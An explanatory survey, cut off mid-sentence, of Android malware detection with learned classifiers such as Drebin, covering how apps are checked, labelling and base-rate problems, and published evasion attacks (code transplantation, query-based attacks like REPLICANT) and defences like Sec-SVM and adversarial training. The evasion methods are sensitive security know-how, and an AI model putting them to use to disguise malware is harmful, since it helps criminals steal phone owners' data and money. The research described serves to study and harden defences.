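# Android malware and machine-learning detectors: how each has shaped the other, and who the attackers now are

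## How Android apps are installed and how learned detectors judge them

Android malware is software that harms the owner of a phone or tablet running Android, Google's mobile operating system. Some of it sends text messages to expensive numbers, some copies private data, and some steals bank logins. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) puts Android at about 80% of global smartphone sales in early 2025 and counts more than 1.5 million apps in Google Play, the official store. Nobody can inspect that many programs by hand. For years antivirus companies relied on signatures, patterns that analysts extract from malware they already know. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) notes that signatures are tedious to produce and that malware authors have many ways around them. Researchers and companies therefore turned to learned detectors, which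 use a model trained on labelled examples to decide whether an app is malicious. A learned detector can sometimes recognise malware that no analyst has seen before.

### What an APK contains

An Android app comes as an APK, a single package file. Google's developer guide *Application fundamentals* describes it as an archive holding everything the app needs to run. *Adversarial Patterns* (Bhusal and Rastogi, 2022) lists its standard parts: a manifest, the app's compiled code (in a file called classes.dex), native libraries, images and text, and package metadata. Detectors mostly read the manifest and the compiled code.

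Android runs each app in a sandbox, so by default an app cannot access another app's files or the phone's sensitive functions. To use the location or the camera, an app must declare a permission in its manifest, and the user must grant it. The manifest also declares most of the app's components, such as its screens and background services, and the kinds of messages they respond to from the system or other apps. The manifest therefore shows much of what an app can do before anyone runs it.

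### Store installation, sideloading and the points of control

A developer who publishes through Google Play can upload a bundle, which phones cannot install directly. According to Google, the store's servers then generate an APK with only the code and resources that a particular device needs. Sideloading means installing an app from outside an official store, for example from a web link or a message. The user then gets the APK from whoever is offering it. People sideload for ordinary reasons. *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion* (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024), written by Google staff, cites regions with poor connectivity or no access to a trusted store. It also reproduces an internal Google ranking from 2022 of the techniques malware abuses most, which includes direct downloads from web addresses and store apps that prompt the user to install something from elsewhere.

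A defender can check an app at three points:

- **Store review.** Before an app appears in Google Play, Google analyses it automatically, both by reading its code and by running it, and refers anything suspicious to a human analyst. It also looks at the developer's account, history and payments.
- **Installation.** When a user sideloads an app, Google Play Protect, the malware scanner built into Android devices that carry Google's services, compares it with known malware and applies a learned model on the phone. According to Google's *On-device protections*, it may also ask the user to upload an unfamiliar app's data for closer analysis. It can warn the user or, in extreme cases, block the installation.
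- **On the device.** The same scanner re-examines installed apps daily, wherever they came from, and can disable or remove them.

Sideloaded apps skip store review, the only check with plenty of time. A store can run an app on a server and have a person look at the result. At installation the user is waiting, and people learn to skip slow checks.

### Drebin, a detector built to run on a phone

That constraint shaped Drebin, the learned detector that later researchers have used most often as a reference point. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) wanted Drebin to be fast enough to check a download on the phone itself. Drebin uses only static features, which are facts read from an app's files without running the app, and sorts them into eight groups. Several groups concern API calls, an app's requests to functions that the operating system provides.

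| Feature group | Source | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | Manifest | Hardware the app asks for, such as the camera or GPS |
| Requested permissions | Manifest | Permissions the app declares, such as sending text messages |
| App components | Manifest | Names of the app's screens, services and other parts |
| Filtered intents | Manifest | System events the app listens for, such as the phone finishing its start-up |
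| Restricted API calls | Code | Calls that Android allows only with a permission |
| Used permissions | Code | Requested permissions that the code really makes use of |
| Suspicious API calls | Code | Calls common in malware, such as reading the device's identifier |
| Network addresses | Code | Internet addresses and host names written in the code |

An app that makes a restricted API call without requesting the matching permission may be designed to break through Android's protections. Component names can also help identify malware, because variants of one family often share them.

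Drebin pools every distinct feature found in any app of the collection into one set *S*, which in the original experiments had about 545,000 members. It then describes each app *x* by a vector with one position per feature: 1 if the app has the feature, 0 if not. Nearly all positions are 0, because a single app contains only a tiny fraction of the features, so the program need only store the ones that are present. (The collection that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues used in 2025 yields 1,461,078 features by the same recipe.)

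The learning step assigns a weight *w* to each feature. Drebin uses a linear support vector machine, a method that looks for the flat boundary separating malicious from harmless training apps by the widest margin. The score of a new app is then just a sum over the features it contains:

*f(x)* = Σ *w*ₛ, for every feature *s* present in *x*

Drebin classifies the app as malicious if *f(x)* exceeds a threshold *t*. For FakeInstaller, a family of fake app installers that ran up charges through premium text messages, the five features with the largest weights had average contributions of 1.12, 0.84, 0.57, 0.52 and 0.50, for a total of 3.55. Four of the five concern text messaging or telephone hardware. Because the score is a sum, Drebin can also show the user which features contributed most to it, which makes false alarms easier to recognise.

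Training happens on a separate computer. The phone receives a finished model of about 280 kilobytes and needs ten seconds on average to check an app.

Arp and colleagues tested the method on 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps collected between August 2010 and October 2012. It caught 94% of the malicious apps and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. It detected more of the malware than nine of ten commercial antivirus scanners, though the scanners raised fewer false alarms (0.3% at most). Among the twenty largest malware families, it did badly only on Gappusin, whose apps mainly download other malicious apps. These apps contained too little overtly malicious behaviour for the sum to pass the threshold. They resemble what the field now calls droppers, which look harmless and install the malicious part later.

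### What reading the files misses, and what running the app misses

Gappusin illustrates a general weakness of static detection, which analyzes only the code it is given. Malware can download its harmful code later, or hide it by obfuscation and packing, which rewrite or wrap the code so that it is hard to read without running it. Drebin can detect that an app loads or decrypts hidden code, but not what that code does.

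The alternative is dynamic analysis, which runs an app in a controlled environment and records what it does. Bhusal and Rastogi say these records can include system calls, file access and network traffic. Hidden code has to unpack itself before it can act, so its behaviour shows up even if the file was unreadable. Google says only this kind of analysis reveals some attacks, such as those that depend on a remote server or on code downloaded while the app runs.

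Dynamic analysis takes time and computing power, and it records only what happens during the run. If the malicious part waits for a login, a date or a command, a short automated session may record nothing malicious. To address this, *Don't Trust Us* (2026), which still uses Drebin as its static detector, ran each sample once without any interaction and then again with manual interaction, because automatic tools generate only limited user input on Android.

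Google's 2022 ranking suggests that malware authors exploit gaps in both static and dynamic analysis. Loading code at run time ranked first and obfuscation third; both work mainly against static analysis. Cloaking, where an app behaves differently depending on the device, location, phone carrier or date, ranked eighth. It mainly hinders dynamic analysis, which observes the app in a test environment. The ranking is an internal assessment of priorities with no published counts, so it doesn't show how common each technique is.

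### Measuring a detector, and measuring attacks on it

Two numbers describe most detectors. The detection rate is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless apps that it wrongly flags:

detection rate = malicious apps flagged / all malicious apps

false positive rate = harmless apps flagged / all harmless apps

Lowering Drebin's threshold *t* catches more malware but also flags more harmless apps, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Some designs ease this trade-off, such as *Don't Trust Us*, which replaces the single threshold between malicious and harmless with two, separated by a minimum gap.

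Both numbers describe performance on a particular set of apps, and they may not hold later, for two main reasons. One is an evasion attack, which changes a malicious app so that a trained detector classifies it as harmless but the app still works. Researchers test for this in two ways. A problem-space attack alters the app itself and must keep it working. A feature-space attack alters only the vector of numbers that the detector computes from the app. Feature-space attacks are much easier to run, but the altered vector may not correspond to any app that someone could build. Li and colleagues give the example of deleting a permission that the code uses, which makes the app fail when it runs. A feature-space result is therefore best read as a worst case for the defender. Drebin's designers conceded in 2014 that they could not rule out evasion attacks.

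The other reason is drift, change over time in harmless and malicious apps that makes an older model less accurate. Drift can happen even if no attacker knows about the detector. New versions of Android bring new functions, developers adopt new code libraries, and criminals move to new kinds of fraud. The original Drebin experiment could not measure drift because it split its apps at random, with two thirds for training and one third for testing, so the model learned from apps newer than some of those it was tested on. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report a stricter test, with training apps from 2017 to 2019 and test apps from 2020 to 2022. Drebin detected 77% of the malware in that test, at a false positive rate of about 0.4%. Drift may not be the only cause of the fall from 94% in the 2014 experiment, because the apps and the operating point both differ.

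### Where the labels come from

All these figures depend on knowing which apps are malicious. Most research collections rely for this on VirusTotal, an online service that submits a file to dozens of antivirus engines and reports how many flagged it. VirusTotal gives no overall verdict, so researchers have to decide how many flags are enough to label an app malicious. In a typical result, given as an example in *MH-1M* (2025), 34 of 72 engines flagged a file.

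*Maat* (Salem, Banescu and Pretschner, 2020) notes that there is no standard way to interpret VirusTotal results. *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 papers that use VirusTotal and found that researchers combine the engines' often conflicting labels in various ways. Arp and colleagues chose ten well-known scanners and required two of them to agree. *MH-1M* recommends a threshold of four or more engines because a model trained with that threshold performed best. This criterion is slightly worrying because a threshold can make a detector score well by discarding the hard cases.

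There are many hard cases. In *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of apps from 2013 to 2025, raising the number of engines that must flag an app from four to ten removes 58% of the malware samples. The remaining samples are the ones the industry agrees on, which are presumably easier to detect. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) measured how the threshold affects one learned detector. It used a score from 0 to 1 that averages, over successive months, how well the detector balances catching malware against raising false alarms. The detector scored 0.83 with a threshold of four engines and 0.77 with two. Two papers that use different thresholds can therefore correctly report different results for the same detector.

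Labels also change as antivirus companies update their products. *AndroTruth* (2025) notes that when Drebin's malware was rescanned, about 19% of the family labels no longer matched the originals. A changed family name does not make a malicious app harmless, but it does show that the reference labels are judgments made at a particular time. The Drebin comparison is also somewhat circular, because malware that all ten scanners missed went into the harmless set, where a correct detection by Drebin would have counted as a false alarm.

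### Why one false alarm in a hundred can be too many

Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 78% and a false positive rate of 1%, close to what *DeepTrust*, the winning entry in a 2025 research competition, achieved on unaltered apps. It scans 10,000 apps, of which 10% are malicious, roughly the mix in most of that competition's data. It flags 780 of the 1,000 malicious apps and 90 of the 9,000 harmless ones, so 780 of its 870 alarms, or about 90%, are correct.

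Now let 0.1% of the apps be malicious. There are 10 malicious apps, of which the detector flags about 8, and 9,990 harmless ones, of which it flags about 100. Only about 7% of the alarms are right. The detector is exactly the same. In general, if *p* is the share of apps that are malicious, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

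and when *p* is very small, the harmless apps swamp everything else. In the training set of *Don't Trust Us*, where 43% of the apps are malicious, the same detector's alarms would be right 98% of the time. Research collections tend to be rich in malware because a model needs examples to learn from, and this flatters any figure that depends on the mix.

Arp and colleagues considered a 1% false positive rate acceptable because the average American smartphone had 41 installed apps in 2012. But if errors were independent, about a third of such phones would show at least one false alarm. False alarms do more harm when a scanner covers a whole store or population of phones. Users lose apps they need, honest developers lose customers, and people learn to dismiss warnings. If one app in a thousand is malicious, the detector in the example would need a false positive rate below 0.08%, with no loss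 in detection, for even half of its alarms to be correct.

Because of this, the operator of a deployed detector cannot keep lowering the threshold until it catches the remaining malware, and has to let some doubtful apps through or pay for a second check. Human review helps, as in Google's store, but at the lower malware share an analyst would open about 108 flagged apps to find 8 malicious ones. An attacker only needs an app to score below the threshold, and because the operator has had to set it high, the app can still look somewhat suspicious.

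Li and colleagues describe the exchange between attackers and defenders in the research literature as an arms race. It is harder to establish whether the same is true outside the laboratory. Attackers may change their malware to evade detectors, or because Android has a new version or a fraud no longer makes money. Defenders may retrain detectors because attackers have adapted, or merely because the old model is out of date. It is also unclear whether detection can keep pace. Arp and colleagues found that Drebin struggled with a malware family it had never seen. Including ten examples in the training data raised average detection by more than 25 percent, but someone first had to find and label them.

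## Laboratory attacks on research detectors

Drebin adds up weights, and some of them are negative, because features common in harmless apps count in an app's favour. A malicious app can therefore keep every feature that incriminates it and still pass, if it gains enough features of the other kind. For a set *A* of added features, the new score is

*f(x′)* = *f(x)* + Σ *w*ₛ, for every feature *s* in *A*

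and Drebin calls the app harmless once this no longer exceeds the threshold *t*. Since 2016 researchers have measured how often such evasion attacks succeed, against Drebin and against newer learned detectors. The early experiments gave the attacker a lot of help, such as full knowledge of the detector or permission to edit numbers instead of an app. Later ones took these advantages away. That matters more than the success rates themselves, which were high from the start.

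### Changing the numbers a detector reads

By 2016 researchers knew that small, carefully chosen changes to a picture could make a neural network (a model built from layers of simple weighted units) misclassify it. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) tested whether malware detectors had the same weakness. This was uncertain because every pixel in a picture can be changed slightly, whereas a Drebin-style vector holds only zeros and ones, and a program has to keep working after it is changed.

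One research team found no public neural detector that used static features, so it trained several of its own on the original Drebin collection. The team's reference design missed 6% to 10% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1% to 4% of the harmless apps, depending on the mix of apps in training. The simulated attacker knew everything about the network and could add at most 20 features, all of types that an app declares in its manifest. With 13 to 15 features added on average, the reference design missed 63% to 69% of the malware it had previously caught. Across all the networks, the figure was mostly between 60% and 80%, with extremes of 35% and 84%. Malicious apps in the collection have 62 features on average, so an app with 20 more does not stand out.

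When Grosse and colleagues trained a network on manifest features alone, the attack's success rate rose to as much as 99%. A likely reason is that the attacker could now add to every kind of feature the detector used.

They allowed only additions to the manifest, because these should not change what an app does. They altered feature vectors rather than packaged apps, so the attack, though careful, was still a feature-space attack.

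### Changing the app itself

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Android HIV*, altered the compiled code and rebuilt the APK. They also stopped assuming that the attacker knows the model. In their weakest scenario the attacker knows only which features the detector reads. In stronger ones the attacker also has the training data, or can submit apps to the detector and see the verdict, or both. (They set aside attacks that tamper with the training data, on the ground that attackers seldom have access to it.)

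An attacker who cannot see the model can train a stand-in and attack that instead, hoping that whatever fools the stand-in also fools the target. Against Drebin, the best-informed attacker cut the detection rate from 97% to 1% with an average of 3.5 additions per app. An attacker who had only the list of features got 60% of the malware through. The detection rate of MaMaDroid, which models which groups of functions an app's code calls and in what order, fell from 96% to 1% in the case most favourable to the attacker.

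These figures depend heavily on which changes the attacker can make. When Chen and colleagues let the attacker alter only 104 features, 91% of the altered apps fooled the stand-in model but just 9% fooled Drebin. With 1,450 features, the shares were 98% and 74%. The best results against MaMaDroid relied on a design flaw that a simple filter would largely have fixed. With changes meant to survive that filter, the attack succeeded between 45% and 64% of the time across four versions of the model, even at its stronger setting.

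The malware dated from 2010 to 2012 and the harmless apps from 2014, so the detectors may have learned partly to tell old apps from new ones. Chen and colleagues checked that altered apps installed and started on a phone. They found it hard to verify further that the malware still worked, and presumed that it did because the added code does nothing.

### The inverse mapping problem

By 2020, researchers had published many attacks that were hard to compare because each made its own assumptions about what an attacker could change. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, published that year by Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, set out a common framework. A detector computes a vector φ(*z*) from an app *z*, and a feature-space attack looks for a change δ such that the detector classifies φ(*z*) + δ as harmless. The inverse mapping problem is that there is no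 corresponding way to turn a vector back into an app, because many apps can share one vector and some vectors belong to no working app.

Even a change that is possible seldom comes alone. To add a call to one function, an attacker may also have to supply its inputs and the supporting code it depends on, and these bring features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features. If η stands for them, the altered app *z′* ends up at

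φ(*z′*) = φ(*z*) + δ + η

and η can push the score in either direction. The attacker usually cannot calculate it in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack on an app can exist only if a feature-space attack on it exists. They show that a feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space attack if the attacker can alter the app to produce every permitted change to the vector exactly, with no side effects. A detector that withstands every permitted change to the vector is therefore also safe from altered apps, but one that fails a feature-space test might still be safe in practice if attackers lack that ability.

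Pierazzi and colleagues set four requirements for a realistic attack. First, the attacker must be able to make the changes automatically, using methods available to them. Second, the altered malware must do what the original did, which has to be checked by testing because no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. Third, the app must look genuine to a person who inspects it. Fourth, the disguise must survive ordinary clean-up, such as software that strips out unused code before the detector reads the app. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, the attack by Grosse and colleagues does not meet the fourth requirement, because a defender could look for permissions that an app requests but never uses.

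Their own attack transplants code from harmless apps into malware, where it never runs. They tested it on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, assuming an attacker who knew everything about the detector. They deliberately split the apps into training and test sets at random rather than by date, so that they could separate the effect of the attack from that of drift. Every altered app evaded the detector, whether that was Drebin or Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin. Most alterations took under 100 seconds.

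That 100% counts only the apps that the software could rebuild. Pierazzi and colleagues left out the failures because they considered them bugs in a research tool, not flaws in the idea. Leaving them out is reasonable for testing whether such malware can exist, but less helpful for estimating how much of it an attacker could produce. An extended journal version of the paper appeared in 2025, and later researchers have reused the work's method and its collection of transplantable code.

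### Whether the altered malware still works

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, went back to the older attacks and checked what came out of them. They were proposing a rival attack, so they had an interest in finding faults, but their counts are specific. The original code of Pierazzi and colleagues produced 4 working packages from 100 malicious apps when aimed at Drebin, and none when aimed at Sec-SVM. After one repair all 100 apps built and installed, but none of the 50 that Scano and colleagues examined more closely ran properly. After another repair all 50 ran, and 32 behaved as the original malware did. (That is the count in the paper's table; its text gives 38.)

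None of the first four ran properly either, so "working packages" is inaccurate for them. They had passed only the check that most earlier papers used, which is whether the app installs. Scano and colleagues ran each original app and its altered version on a real phone, with the same automated interaction, and compared the calls that each made to the operating system.

This test can also fail apps that still work. A call may be missing because the automated session took a different path through the app. DroidBreaker itself passed on 46 of its 50 apps, and the measuring software was at fault in two of the four failures. Old research code also stops working properly as the software it relies on changes, and Scano and colleagues found that the transplantation attack depended heavily on particular software versions. The 32 out of 50 is therefore a rough figure for one repaired implementation,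 but it still counts strongly against the assumption that code which never runs cannot harm an app.

The transplantation attack also had side effects. Against Drebin, it was meant to change an average of 5.0 features but changed 20.7, and the altered apps grew by about 24%. DroidBreaker, which makes much smaller changes, had to change an average of one feature to get past Drebin and about six to get past Sec-SVM. This matches what a pure feature-space attack achieved on the same apps, so the inverse mapping problem gave these two detectors very little protection.

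Scano and colleagues also reject two of the four conditions. They write that no learned malware detector includes the clean-up that an attack is supposed to survive, and that unused code is hard to identify reliably. Nor has anyone tested with real analysts whether transplanted code looks genuine. They consider fooling a detector and fooling a person to be different goals. This seems right when no person reviews the scanner's results. In a store such as Google's, where people review suspicious apps, appearance also matters, but only once an app has been flagged.

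### Attackers who see only the detector's output

Bostani and Moonsamy's EvadeDroid, first released in 2021, and He, Xia and colleagues' AdvDroidZero, published in 2023, work without knowledge of the detector's model. The attacker submits an altered app, checks the detector's confidence score for malware, and uses it to guide the next change. Both attacks add code from harmless apps, as Pierazzi and colleagues do.

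Scano and colleagues re-ran AdvDroidZero with up to 40 queries per app. On a collection with test apps from 2018, it succeeded against an average of 84% of the malware across four detectors. On a collection with test apps from 2020 to 2022, the average was 31% across three detectors. The attack produced a usable package for only 66 of 100 apps, and 28 of the 50 apps they ran behaved as before. Allowing for these failures, they estimated its success against Drebin at 48% on the older collection and 18% on the newer one, down from raw figures of 84% and 31%.

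One attack's scores varied this much in one team's tests, which is a good reason to treat the scores of all these early attacks as a historical record. They established that evasion was possible under weaker and weaker assumptions, but they do not show which attack is strongest, because the attacks used different apps, detectors and sets of modifications.

### REPLICANT: yes-or-no answers and 20 queries

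A confidence score still helps an attacker considerably, but a real scanner may return only a verdict. The attacker in *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026) sees only a verdict of malicious or harmless for each query, and gets at most 20 queries per app.

The attacker trains REPLICANT on a stand-in model using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. It learns when to alter an app further, which alteration to make, and when to query the detector. Once trained, it can apply this strategy to malware and detectors that were not used in training, whereas the earlier Android attacks started over with every app.

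McFadden and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google Play, dated 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. They counted an app as malware if at least two VirusTotal engines flagged it. The targets were seven detectors:

- a linear model like Drebin's, and Sec-SVM;
- a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees;
- DeepDrebin, a neural network of the kind Grosse and colleagues attacked;
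- RAMDA, a neural detector designed to resist evasion;
- HCC, which learns to place similar apps close together;
- DRMD, itself trained by reinforcement learning.

Each of the seven detectors came in three versions, which used the 10,000 most informative of Drebin's features, a set of 11,912 that groups related functions together, or a small set of 379. Each version was trained separately on data from two different years. A stand-in and its target could differ in any of these respects, so there were 7 × 7 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 1,764 pairings. A stand-in and its target never trained on the same half of a year's data, and McFadden and colleagues repeated every test ten times with different random choices. The test malware came from the year after the target's training data, as it would for a detector in use.

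They also tested the older attacks under the same conditions. These attacks could get confidence scores from the stand-in but not from the target. They drew on the same stock of transplantable code, except for AdvDroidZero, which got a smaller selection because it did worse with the full one. The results are therefore new measurements, made under stricter rules than those in the original papers.

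| Attack | Success, stand-in matches target | Success, all 1,764 pairings | Average queries, all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| Random choice | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% | 11.7 |

When the type of model, features and training year all matched, REPLICANT needed 3.6 queries on average, and its success rate ranged from 90.2% against DRMD to 99.9% against RAMDA.

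REPLICANT's success rate did not fall when only the training year differed. It was 87.4% with a different type of model but the same features, 78.8% with the same type of model but different features, and 73.0% when all three differed. Not knowing the target's features hurt the attacker more than not knowing its model, probably because some modifications don't affect any feature the target uses. Against DRMD, with all three different, REPLICANT's success rate was only 41.1%.

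McFadden and colleagues attribute the older attacks' weaker results to their reliance on the stand-in's confidence, which becomes a poor guide as the stand-in and the target diverge. The drops for EvadeDroid and Pierazzi and colleagues' attack fit this explanation. AdvDroidZero's results did not drop, but in both columns it did about as well as choosing at random.

It is less clear how much of REPLICANT's lead comes from its design. McFadden and colleagues also adapted five learning-based attacks from research on Windows malware. The best reached 73.2% across all pairings, well above the older Android attacks and 5.6 percentage points below REPLICANT.

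### What random choice says about the detectors

The random-choice attacker in the table picks modifications at random from the same stock as REPLICANT, and decides at random when to submit the result. Its success rate is 59.4%, about three quarters of REPLICANT's 78.8%. About 19 percentage points of REPLICANT's success rate therefore come from learning, and the rest comes from the modifications themselves and from having 20 attempts.

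In these results, adding pieces of ordinary code at random is enough to make the detectors classify a large share of previously detected malware as harmless, even though all the malicious code is still there. Attackers do not need an expert search for a rare combination of changes, so defenders cannot rely on few attackers finding a way to evade detection, or on patching the gap when they do. The detectors seem to weigh signs of normality against signs of malice, as Drebin's sum does. This works well on apps that nobody has tampered with, because malware tends to contain less of what ordinary apps contain, but it works badly once somebody deliberately adds ordinary code. Keeping the model secret is not much of a defence either, since the random attacker does not use its details.

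Even the random attack took skill to prepare. Someone first had to extract thousands of code fragments from harmless apps and record how each one changes the features, and the software excluded choices that would clash or have no effect. Its success also varied widely between detectors. When the attacker's features matched the target's, random choice succeeded 82.6% of the time against RAMDA, the detector built to resist evasion, and 16.8% of the time against DRMD. Under the same conditions, REPLICANT beat DRMD 90.2% of the time. A robust detector must be able to resist random choice, but that ability is little evidence that it can resist a better attack.

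### What the success rates leave out

McFadden and colleagues computed the outcome from the features they knew each code fragment would add, without rebuilding the altered apps. This restricts the attacker much more than a free choice of numbers would, but it assumes that the transplants work and have the expected effect. The tests by Scano and colleagues give reason to doubt both assumptions. If only 32 in 50 altered apps still worked, as with the repaired attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, the 78.8% would fall to about 50%. This is only an illustration, because McFadden and colleagues followed the later journal version's rules for avoiding clashes, and that version's failure rate may be lower. An attacker whose app breaks can also try a different alteration.

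Within each feature set and repetition, McFadden and colleagues tested attacks only on malware that all seven detectors had caught, so that they would not credit an attack for apps a detector already missed. These apps are presumably the easiest to detect, and an attack might succeed more often on malware that a detector only just catches.

REPLICANT's 78.8% success rate covers only malware that the detectors caught without the attack, not all malware. Detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 63.8% of the malware from 2022 with no attack at all. If REPLICANT's success rate held for everything they did catch, the attack would lower the detection rate from about 36% to about 8%. That drop of 28 or 29 percentage points is less than half of what the detectors already missed. Drift explains only part of those earlier misses, because the same detectors also missed 35.6% of the 2021 malware that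 was left out of their training. The low labelling threshold probably contributes too, because it counts as malware some apps that most antivirus engines consider harmless.

When the threshold rises from two engines to four, the detectors miss 46.9% of the 2022 malware instead of 63.8%. The attacks also improve, with REPLICANT rising to 94.1% and random choice to 81.8%. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to better stand-ins, which also learn from the cleaner labels, and to a larger test set, since all seven detectors now agree on more of the malware. Stricter labels may not always favour the attacker, however. AdvDroidZero reached only 31% in the tests by Scano and colleagues, which used a collection with a threshold above ten engines, though that collection differed in other ways too.

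Age has a similar effect. Against malware from the target's own training year REPLICANT succeeded 70.0% of the time, and against malware from three years later 95.4%. So a detector that nobody retrains misses more malware on its own, and what it still catches becomes easier to disguise. (McFadden and colleagues also use REPLICANT to harden detectors against attack.)

None of the seven targets is a commercial product, and all judge an app by static features alone. A company can combine such a model with signatures, dynamic analysis and information about the developer. Dynamic analysis is particularly relevant here because transplanted code that never runs doesn't change the malware's recorded behaviour. But when Scano and colleagues submitted apps altered by DroidBreaker to about 70 commercial engines, the average share of engines that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13%. Neither experiment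 shows whether criminals use such methods.

Neither team tested its attack against limits on queries. The operator of a real scanner might restrict how many apps one person can submit, or notice a series of nearly identical ones. How much these measures would help depends on where the scanner runs. A company can monitor submissions to its own server, but it might not learn the verdicts of a model stored on a phone, as Drebin was meant to be.

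Even a strict limit would not stop all the attacks. McFadden and colleagues also prepared each app entirely on the stand-in, then presented the finished version to the target without further adjustment. This succeeded 43.3% of the time across all pairings, 59.4% when the stand-in matched the target, and 4.2% against DRMD when the stand-in differed from it in every respect.

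## Laboratory defences and the 2025 public competition

Even randomly added code fooled most of the detectors that McFadden and colleagues tested, because ordinary features lower an app's score. A defender can limit how far a single feature lowers the score, as in Sec-SVM, the hardened version of Drebin that several of the attacks targeted. Another defence is adversarial training, in which the defender disguises known malware in advance and trains the detector on the result.

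### Sec-SVM: a limit on every weight

Drebin's training gives a few features very large weights, so an attacker who knows which ones needs to change only those. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) proposed spreading the weight more evenly across features.

Suppose a detector flags every app with a score above zero, and a malicious app scores 1.5. The app lacks three features, A, B and C, that are common in harmless apps. Here are two detectors in which the weights of A, B and C add up to −3:

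| Weights of A, B, C | Score before | A added | A and B added | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.4, −0.3, −0.3 | 1.5 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| −1, −1, −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

An attacker can evade detection by adding feature A alone if the weights are uneven, but needs to add two features if they are even. Adding all three features gives the same score either way, so even weights make evasion harder but don't prevent it.

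More generally, if an app's score is *m* above the threshold and no weight is larger than *M* in size, each change lowers the score by at most *M*. The attacker therefore needs at least *m*/*M* changes, and the defender should keep the largest weight small. Drebin's ordinary training looks for the weights that minimise

½ Σ *w*ₖ² + *C* Σ max(0, 1 − *y*ᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ))

The first sum runs over the features and discourages large weights. The second runs over the training apps, with *y*ᵢ equal to +1 for a malicious app and −1 for a harmless one, and penalises apps that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. *C* sets the balance between the two sums. Sec-SVM minimises the same expression but also requires every weight to stay between a lower and an upper limit. Demontis and colleagues chose the limits by trying several combinations and judging each mainly by its accuracy on unaltered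 apps and, to a small extent, by its accuracy under a simulated attack.

Demontis and colleagues trained the detectors on 30,000 apps from the original Drebin collection and ran a feature-space attack with full knowledge of the model. At a false positive rate of 1%, changing two features cut Drebin's detection rate to 60%, while Sec-SVM's fell to that level only after fifteen changes. They call this an improvement of about ten times, though fifteen changes is only seven and a half times as many as two. The largest feature weight averaged 0.5 in Sec-SVM and about 2.5 in Drebin.

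Sec-SVM's detection rate on unaltered malware was only slightly lower than Drebin's. The model is also larger, because it has to keep many redundant features in use, whereas Drebin can work without most features.

Demontis and colleagues expected that an attacker forced to make many changes would probably break the app or leave traces. That argument is weaker now that software can make the changes, and DroidBreaker needed only about six to get past Sec-SVM. When the simulated attacker in the 2017 experiment made a great many changes, the vectors of malicious and harmless apps became nearly the same. Demontis and colleagues concluded that the weakness then lies in the features, and that no learning method, however it weights them, could separate the two groups well.

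### Adversarial training

Adversarial training can be used with neural networks as well as with linear detectors like Drebin. The defender looks for the model that solves

min over *θ* of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over *x′* in Δ(*x*) of *L*(*f*_θ(*x′*), *y*) ]

This is easiest to read from the inside out:

- *x* is the vector of an app drawn from the training data *D*, and *y* is its correct label.
- Δ(*x*) is the set of permitted alterations, meaning every vector *x′* that the attacker could turn *x* into.
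- *f*_θ is the detector, and *θ* stands for all its adjustable numbers, such as Drebin's weights.
- *L* is the loss, which measures how wrong a verdict is. It is large when the detector confidently calls malware harmless.
- The maximum picks the alteration with the largest loss, which is the best disguise available.
- E is the average over the training data, and the minimum adjusts *θ* to make that average as small as possible.

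The detector thus learns from the permitted version of each malicious app that is hardest to detect. It must also keep learning from harmless apps, or it could reach a low loss by flagging everything.

If Δ(*x*) allows one addition in the three-feature example, the worst-case score is −0.9 for the uneven detector and 0.5 for the even one, so training would move the weights towards −1, −1, −1. Sec-SVM is close to a special case of adversarial training. Demontis and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, for a linear detector and an attacker who changes few features, limiting the largest weight is the best protection against the worst alteration.

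Nobody can find the exact maximum for a neural network, because there are too many candidates. McFadden and colleagues' stock of transplantable code has 3,143 fragments that affect Drebin's features, and there are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose ten of them. The defender therefore runs an attack and hopes it comes close to the worst case. Li and colleagues concluded that adversarial training depends on whether the defender can identify the most powerful attack, and that effective defences often require knowing which changes the attacker can make.

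Even with a good attack, the benefit of adversarial training varies. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, tested it on several Android detectors and found that its success depends on how the model, features and data fit together. The ratio of altered to unaltered examples determines the balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy. Training on alterations that correspond to working apps helped preserve accuracy but made the detector more robust only under some conditions. They also suggest that a linear detector, which has little flexibility, may forget earlier altered examples as it adjusts to new ones.

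### The ELSA competition

Researchers have usually tested such defences on their own data with their own choice of attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems*, argue that the lack of comprehensive evaluation frameworks limits what anyone knows about their robustness. A public competition at the 2025 SaTML conference, a meeting on secure and trustworthy machine learning, gave every entrant the same data and the same attacks. ELSA, a European Union project on secure and safe AI, ran it in three tracks:

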